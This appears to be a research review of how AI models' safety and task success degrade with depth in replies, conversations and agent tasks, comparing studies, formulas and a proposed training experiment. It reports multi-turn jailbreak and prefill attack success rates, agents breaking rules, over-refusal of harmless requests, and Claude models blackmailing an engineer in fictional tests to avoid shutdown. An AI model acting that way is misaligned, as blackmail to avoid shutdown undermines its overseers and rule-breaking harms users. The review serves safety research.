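*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline, in which each step has the same probability r of success and a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. Accumulated exposure alone would produce this decline.

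Mittal also argues that the risk rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But this drop doesn't show that the risk rises, just as a falling safe rate doesn't. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant.

Better evidence of rising risk comes from a task in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps. If the risk per step had stayed the same, it would have succeeded in about 76% of runs with 16 steps, but it succeeded in only 13%. For some combinations of model and task, success evidently drops too sharply for a constant risk per step to explain.

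Mittal's projections to longer tasks don't follow the geometric law either. At the average reliability of 0.61 per step, the law gives a success rate of about 2% after 8 steps, but the paper reports 42% after 8 steps and 24% after 100. Mittal averaged over models and tasks with different reliabilities, which may explain the gap. The unreliable ones fail early, leaving the reliable ones, so the average curve flattens, as it does when fragile conversations fail first.

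In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that success declines faster than geometrically. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, the model would have succeeded on 33.0% of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks.

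However, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than the geometric prediction. The prediction for DeepSeek V3 was 74.5%, and it reached 84.8%. The groups of tasks also differed in more than length. The average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 0.90 on short coding tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues' evidence that early errors persist includes a rise in the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete, from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But failures that early may simply mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

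*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the best-known model of agent reliability, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Under this distribution, the risk of failure at time t is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, so k = 1 means a constant risk. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which means that the risk per minute drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. For humans, k was about 0.37, so the risk dropped more steeply.

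These estimates come from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from recording when each run went wrong, so they too may reflect differences in fragility. They are also uncertain for rare failures. Another curve fits the data slightly better, and the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the longest task an agent could complete 99% of the time. The same problem would affect safety research, where a failure in 1% of runs can be unacceptable.

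*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded the step at which each run ended. In 84,540 runs, agents could claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one, and claiming early counted as failure. About 6.2% failed at the first step. By the end, 17.6% had failed, which implies an average risk of only about 0.7% at each of the other 19 steps.

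The models behind the average followed different patterns. The risk was nearly flat for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak later, which constant differences in fragility can't produce. Claiming early breaks no safety rule, and all the models are now old, but the study shows that a single curve for "LLM agents" could describe none of these models well. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies a similar method to the first wrong answer a model gives when a user keeps pushing back, which also tests accuracy.

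### What data each scale needs

None of the safety studies provides everything needed to separate rising risk from accumulated exposure, and the gap is widest for agents.

| Scale | Data needed | Closest available data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Where harm begins in replies that the model writes itself, and how often it recovers at each depth | Refusal rates after prefills of 5 to 2,500 tokens | First failures by token position |
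| Turns | The full sequence of labels for each conversation, with requests in random order | Jamil and Schmitt: all label sequences over three turns | Longer conversations and random order |
| Steps | The step of each first violation, and how many runs and opportunities reached that step | Asif and colleagues: unsafe runs under different turn limits | First-failure rates over long tasks |

Prefill tests already measure recovery at each token depth separately from accumulated exposure. For turns, Salmani and Lewis's data would be the most useful addition because their conversations are 17 times as long as those in TAF-MED.

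For agents, even studies that examine timing rarely measure it in steps. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared runs of the same tasks with and without instructions to keep working until the task was complete. In 439 pairs, the agent broke a rule only in the run with these instructions. Half of those violations came before the software had sent any reminder to continue, so the reminders can explain at most half of the increase. *Unfinished-Bench* attributes the increase to the instructions to keep working.

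But the instruction also made the runs longer, and the median transcript grew from 74 to 169 kilobytes. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of ordinary runs and its risk per kilobyte stays the same, it would break a rule in about 40% of runs 2.3 times as long. Dividing violations by the number of steps or opportunities would show how much of the increase remains after accounting for length.

Such measurements require many runs when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's risk had doubled from 2% to 4% per step, a researcher would need about 1,140 runs at each of the two depths. If the later depth is step 50 and the risk before it is 2% per step, about 3,000 runs would have to start for 1,140 to reach that step without a failure. Pooling ten neighboring steps would reduce the number to a few hundred, which a developer that already records its agents' sessions could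 collect.

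## Whether sparse training signal explains all three scales

According to the sparse-supervision hypothesis, safety behavior fails late only because safety examples in training tend to come early, and position itself has no effect. If so, a model trained to refuse only at turn 20 should refuse less reliably at turn 1 than at turn 20. Adding safety examples at one depth should also help most at that depth, and less at depths farther from it.

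The difficulty is that models behave safely in many situations they never trained on. If every such success counts as generalization and every failure as a gap in coverage, no result can contradict the hypothesis. *TRACE* has a theorem that makes the assumption about generalization explicit. It limits R, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] B + L.

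B is the total probability the original model would give to unsafe tokens in the contexts the trained model encounters. The coverage ρ is the share of B from contexts that match a training example with the same harmful aim. Training has divided the probability of an unsafe token in those examples by at least e^Δ. The mismatch ε limits how far this probability can differ between an example and the conversation it stands for. L is the risk that training added in uncovered contexts.

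Suppose training made unsafe tokens 20 times less likely (Δ ≈ 3), covered 80% of the risk and added none elsewhere. If ε is 0.5, R is at most 31% of B. If ε is 1.5, the limit is B, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. The condition for a reduction, Δ > 2ε, doesn't include the number of turns, but coverage (ρ) can fall and mismatch (ε) can rise as a conversation grows. In these terms, the sparse-supervision explanation is that ρ falls or ε rises with depth. A researcher could measure both after deciding which tokens count as unsafe.

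### Four rival explanations

At least four other mechanisms could produce late failures. A long context may weaken an instruction's effect, a model may continue its own earlier conduct, the format may change along with the depth, or an adversary may get more attempts and learn from them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case in its favor | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse supervision | Failures follow training coverage, and examples help most at their own depth | Recovery training protected Gemma 2 less after 500 harmful tokens than after 100 | R1 models without further safety training refused plain harmful requests about equally often after short and long reasoning |
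| Diluted instructions | Any added text weakens a rule, and repeating the rule restores it | Warnings protected Claude 2.0 after 205 bad examples | In Gamage's experiment, padding caused none of Llama's extra failures |
| Continuing earlier conduct | Safety depends on what the history contains, whatever its length | Lyu and colleagues turned refusals into harmful answers by inserting harmful text | Essays in the prompt also raised attack success |
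| Change of format | The model already fails at the first turn or step in the new format | Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45% of harmful tool tasks sent in one message | Llama 2 failed more often after longer prefills in the same format |
| Persistent adversary | Failures depend on the number of attempts and on what the adversary can see | GPT-4o failed half as often when Asif and colleagues hid its replies from the simulated user | ChatGPT failed in long crisis conversations in which OpenAI mentions no adversary |

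The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured over 51 replies fits at least three of the explanations in the table: sparse supervision, the model continuing its earlier conduct, and a persistent adversary.

Failure rates can sometimes rise simply because users get more attempts. *SAGE* (2025) reports failure rates of 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% for older models when simulated users had at most 5, 6 and 7 turns. If these are shares of conversations, a constant risk of about 1.17% per turn would give 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%. The Phi-3 models are an exception, with a rate that rose from 6.6% at five turns to 11.5% at seven. A constant risk would give 9.1% at seven turns. These models often refused early in a conversation but not later.

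Some of the explanations can also be true together. The tendency to continue earlier conduct is a default that comes largely from pretraining, and sparse supervision could explain why safety training has not overridden it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a combination for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' harmlessness training had been chat without tools. The researchers suggest that where this training gave too little coverage, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AI characters behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. But the gap they describe is in tool use, so it would exist at the first step of a task as well as at later steps.

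### Where harm is decided in conversations and tasks

Young proves that, within a single reply, training gives no useful signal at positions after the harm is settled. Young offers no theory of how credit should pass between turns, but the algebra in the proof extends to turns and steps if one separates the model's actions from what happens to it.

Let gₜ be the expected harm of the whole session once the t-th user message or tool result has arrived, and hₜ the expected harm after the model has responded to it. Expected harm then changes twice per turn, and the variance of the final harm score splits into two sums:

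Var(Harm) = Σₜ E[(gₜ − hₜ₋₁)²] + Σₜ E[(hₜ − gₜ)²].

The first sum is the harm information in messages and tool results, and the second is that in the model's responses. Only the second can produce a gradient, because training changes only the model. As with tokens, the gradient from response t is the average covariance between hₜ and the direction that makes that response more likely.

When a user openly asks an agent for something harmful, the first response may settle the outcome, and the formula predicts weak signal afterwards. Many agent tasks are different because they start out harmless. Suppose an agent works for 49 steps in which nothing it does affects the harm, then meets a restriction at step 50 and breaks it 20% of the time. Expected harm stays at 0.2 until step 50, then moves to 1 or 0. All the harm information is in the last step:

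0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

So the theorem doesn't predict weak late signal in tasks like this one. The signal is weak or missing only if training seldom reaches the restriction or doesn't score what the agent does there. If 5% of training runs get to step 50, the harm information at that step falls to 0.008. If the reward depends only on whether the agent finished the task, harm never enters the gradient, however often the agent reaches that step.

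A late decision can also get a training signal that is correct on average but very noisy. Methods that give every token in a run the same advantage also update the model on the 49 steps that made no difference, and those updates cancel out only over many runs. If each step contributes equally to the noise, the total update is about seven times (√50) as noisy as one based on step 50 alone, so it takes about 50 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

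Ma and colleagues ran into two of these problems when they used reinforcement learning on conversations. With a single token budget for the whole conversation, their model learned to use up the budget on long replies to the easy early turns, so its replies to the harder later turns were cut off or missing. A separate limit for each turn fixed this. They also rewarded only the final turn, where their simulated attacks make the harmful request. When they spread the reward over all the turns instead, the model became less safe, so feedback at more turns is not always better. The formula suggests that this is because early replies in these conversations have little effect on the harm, and rewarding them mostly adds signal about something else.

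### How one mistake leads to others

An older result from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, links missing training to the length of a task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then over T steps the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

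T²ε.

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10. If the learner kept the same error rate everywhere, it would make only Tε = 0.1 mistakes on average.

The gap comes from what can follow a mistake. One wrong action may lead to a situation that the expert never met. The learner has no training there, so it may err at every remaining step. Ross and colleagues cite an example that shows this growth can really happen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

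T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

With the same numbers, this comes to about 4.7. But only about 9.5% of runs contain any mistake, the same as with a constant error rate. The chance of a first mistake stays at 0.1% per step, and all the extra mistakes come after the first one. The theorem can therefore help explain why failures continue once they start, but not why a first failure would become more likely with depth.

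Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary refusals resembles this kind of imitation, because the examples rarely include a history in which the model has already misbehaved. But the bound is often uninformative. The total loss over T steps can't exceed T anyway, so the bound adds nothing once T reaches 1/ε, which here is 1,000 steps. Below that point, it is still only an upper limit, and a model that generalizes well can stay far below it. The theorem also assumes that the learner faces the same environment as the expert did, so it doesn't cover an adversary who leads the model into unfamiliar situations before the model has made any mistake.

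Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always undo the damage at a cost of 3, the limit in the example would fall from 10 to 0.3. But if the agent has deleted an inbox that nobody can restore, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again.

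Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm, DAgger, to get a low error rate in those situations. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action in every situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. NVIDIA's teacher models, which correct a student at each token of its own output, work in much the same way. Recovery examples also show a model what to do after a mistake, although the model usually didn't write the mistake itself.

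### Training on whole conversations

If models fail in late turns because they were trained on too few examples of them, training on long conversations should help more than training on single exchanges. *SaFeR-Steer* directly compares the two on a 3B-parameter model that accepts images. A dialogue passed the safety test only if its replies averaged at least 2.8 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

| Training | Dialogues that passed |
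|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Single-turn SFT | 21.8% |
| Single-turn SFT and reinforcement learning | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn SFT | 41.6% |
| Multi-turn SFT and reinforcement learning | 55.5% |

This is good evidence that multi-turn examples help in multi-turn tests, but weaker evidence about depth, because the test dialogues came from the same pipeline as the multi-turn training data. A six-turn dialogue also contains six replies to learn from, so the two kinds of training may have used different amounts of data.

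*SaFeR-Steer* also describes a collapse in models that had only single-turn safety training. One passed 73.2% of single-turn tests but 26.9% of multi-turn tests. Much of this gap may come from the scoring. To pass a six-turn dialogue, a model can lose at most one point in total. A model that gets full marks on 73% of its replies would get full marks on six in a row only about 15% of the time, even if it were equally safe at every turn.

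The table gives attack success rates on SafeMT, another team's benchmark, and shows how the benefit varied with dialogue length.

| Turns in the dialogue | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The long test dialogues improved least, which fits the hypothesis because training covered later turns less than early ones. Three-quarters of the dialogues used for reinforcement learning had seven or more turns, but every long dialogue also contains a second turn, and fewer than half of the fine-tuning dialogues reached an eighth. On *SaFeR-Steer*'s own benchmark, however, the model's final replies improved most. The share that failed fell from 55.7% to 2.6%, while 32.2% of dialogues still contained an unsafe reply somewhere. The two tests therefore provide inconsistent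 evidence on whether training helped most at the turns it covered most.

None of these dialogues went beyond the lengths in the training data. *TRACE* provides a clearer test of behavior beyond those lengths, because it trains only on 400 single-turn examples, each with a safe and a rejected reply. It uses a copy of the model with refusal removed to find which tokens in the safe reply lead toward a refusal, and gives those tokens more weight, including early ones whose effect comes later. In the rejected reply, it concentrates on the positions where the model has moved most toward the harmful text.

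Seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27.1% of the time on average after this training, and 58.9% after ordinary DPO on the same examples. The method also had the lowest rate for every attack on the other four models. (The comparison with DPO is more reliable than one with the untrained models, because the paper gives Llama and Qwen-3.5-27B identical starting scores on all seven attacks, probably a copying error.) So changing how a model learns from single replies can prevent many failures in conversation, even with no training examples beyond the first turn.

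The method made Llama refuse more harmless requests, 17.2% of them compared with 5.5% before training. A milder setting cut this to 12.2% and kept the attack success rate at 31.3%. A rival method with almost the same level of needless refusal had an attack success rate of 59.3%, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain the gain. One adaptive attack still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. The tests counted an attack as successful if the model failed on any turn, so they show that single-turn training carried over to conversations, but not how far into a conversation its effect lasted.

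Even when the training data include conversations, the training method matters, so examples at the right turns evidently don't guarantee safe behavior there. *MUSE* (2025) reports attack success rates up to 24% lower than with standard DPO. Ma and colleagues used several methods to train models on the same conversations. *MUSE*'s method did better than DPO on Qwen3-8B (an average safe rate of 85.7% against 80.2%) but slightly worse on Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the methods, Llama's average safe rate ranged from 60.6% to 92.9%.

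*TurnWise* (2026) reports a similar gap outside safety, using a benchmark that compares a model's general ability in single-turn and multi-turn chat. Adding synthetic multi-turn conversations to an open training recipe narrowed the gap considerably, so a lack of multi-turn training data probably explains some of it. But scores also changed when a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, which suggests that the quality of those replies matters too.

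### What a successful repair shows

At each scale, researchers have made models safer both by training them on late positions and by other means.

| Scale | Training aimed at later positions | A repair without such training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Recovery examples cut the success of five-token prefills from 42.1% to 2.8% | Inserting the assistant header again restored most of Gemma 2's refusals after 500 harmful tokens |
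| Turns | Multi-turn SFT raised *SaFeR-Steer*'s pass rate from 12.6% to 41.6% | *TRACE*'s single-turn training left an average attack success rate of 27.1%, against 58.9% for DPO |
| Steps | OpenAI trained a model to remember instructions and found that it stayed aligned for longer, but gave no figures | Restoring a rule after each summary cut Chen's violation rate from 30% to zero |

We therefore can't infer the cause from a successful repair. Recovery examples might fill a gap in training, or they might counteract a model's tendency to continue its own text, whatever made that tendency strong. Likewise, a reminder might restore a rule that the context had diluted, or it might make up for poor training in following distant instructions.

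Kutasov and colleagues' results show that fixing a failure by training on the situations where it occurs doesn't prove that a lack of training there caused it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well in dilemmas much like those in the tests, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the training responses so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

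A much smaller dataset did even better, though it never put the AI in a dilemma. In these chats, a user asked for advice about an ethical problem and the assistant gave a careful answer. Training on three million tokens of these chats cut misbehavior to about 1%. Without the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. The quality of the responses mattered far more than how closely the situations matched the tests.

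Kutasov and colleagues still attribute the failures to a gap in training coverage, and another of their experiments supports this. They added tool definitions to plain-chat harmlessness training and varied the system prompts. Agentic misbehavior fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the user's request. Some of the failures may therefore have depended on the mere presence of tools, which fits the explanation based on format. But the changes to the system prompts may also explain part of the drop.

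Repairs are more informative when they help at one depth and not at another. Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing such a difference. In their study, Llama 2 resisted harmful text at the opening of a reply better after training on openings, and resisted it in the middle of a refusal better after training across positions, although the training across positions also used harder examples. No study of conversation turns has shown as clear a pattern, and there are no comparable measurements for the steps of an agent's task.

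### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would train models on equal amounts of safety data placed at different depths, then test each model at every depth. Olmo 3 7B would be a good choice because its training data are public, so a researcher could remove the existing safety examples before fine-tuning. The researcher would then fine-tune six copies of the model, each on a different version of the safety data.

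| Copy | Where the safety examples lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | The start of a reply, at the first turn or step |
| 2 | After 200 to 400 tokens of a harmful reply |
| 3 | Turns 15 to 25 of a conversation |
| 4 | Steps 80 to 120 of a task |
| 5 | Spread evenly over all these places |
| 6 | No safety examples |

Copies 1 to 5 would train on the same number of refusals to the same harmful requests. All six copies would train on the same amount of long conversation and tool use, so that none got more general training on long contexts.

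The tests would cover four depths at each scale: 0, 25, 300 and 1,000 tokens into a reply; turns 1, 5, 20 and 50 of a conversation; and steps 1, 10, 100 and 200 of an agent's task. In the turn and step tests, the harmful request would come immediately before the reply, to keep the distance between them constant. Every test after the first turn or step would have two versions, one in which the model had behaved safely so far and one in which it had already misbehaved. An earlier checkpoint of the same model should write the bad replies, since models can treat text from another source differently.

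The explanations predict different results:

- If sparse supervision is right, copy 3 should be safest around turn 20 and copy 1 at turn 1, with the benefit fading in between.
- If long contexts dilute instructions, all the copies should get worse by similar amounts as text accumulates, wherever their examples lie.
- If models continue their earlier conduct, the two histories should give very different results at the same depth.
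- If format is the problem, copy 4 should improve at step 1 about as much as at step 100, and copies trained only on chat should already do badly at step 1.

Using fixed messages would exclude a persistent adversary from these comparisons. A separate comparison of one long conversation with 50 fresh chats could then measure the adversary's effect on each copy of the model.

The experiment is large but feasible, with 18 test conditions for each of six copies. If failure rates are between 10% and 20%, about 400 replies from each copy per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two depths in one copy's advantage over another. The total would be 43,200 replies, each from a prepared context. The researcher should also repeat the experiment on a second base model, because Chang and colleagues found that small models' weak spots depend heavily on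 the pretraining run.

Testing each copy outside its own scale would show whether the three kinds of late failure share a cause. If copy 3 also recovered better late in a reply and late in a task, one skill, such as returning to safe behavior after a bad history, might explain all three. If each copy improved only at its own scale, training would have three separate gaps. If copy 1 did as well as the others at every scale, the depth of the examples would not be the problem.
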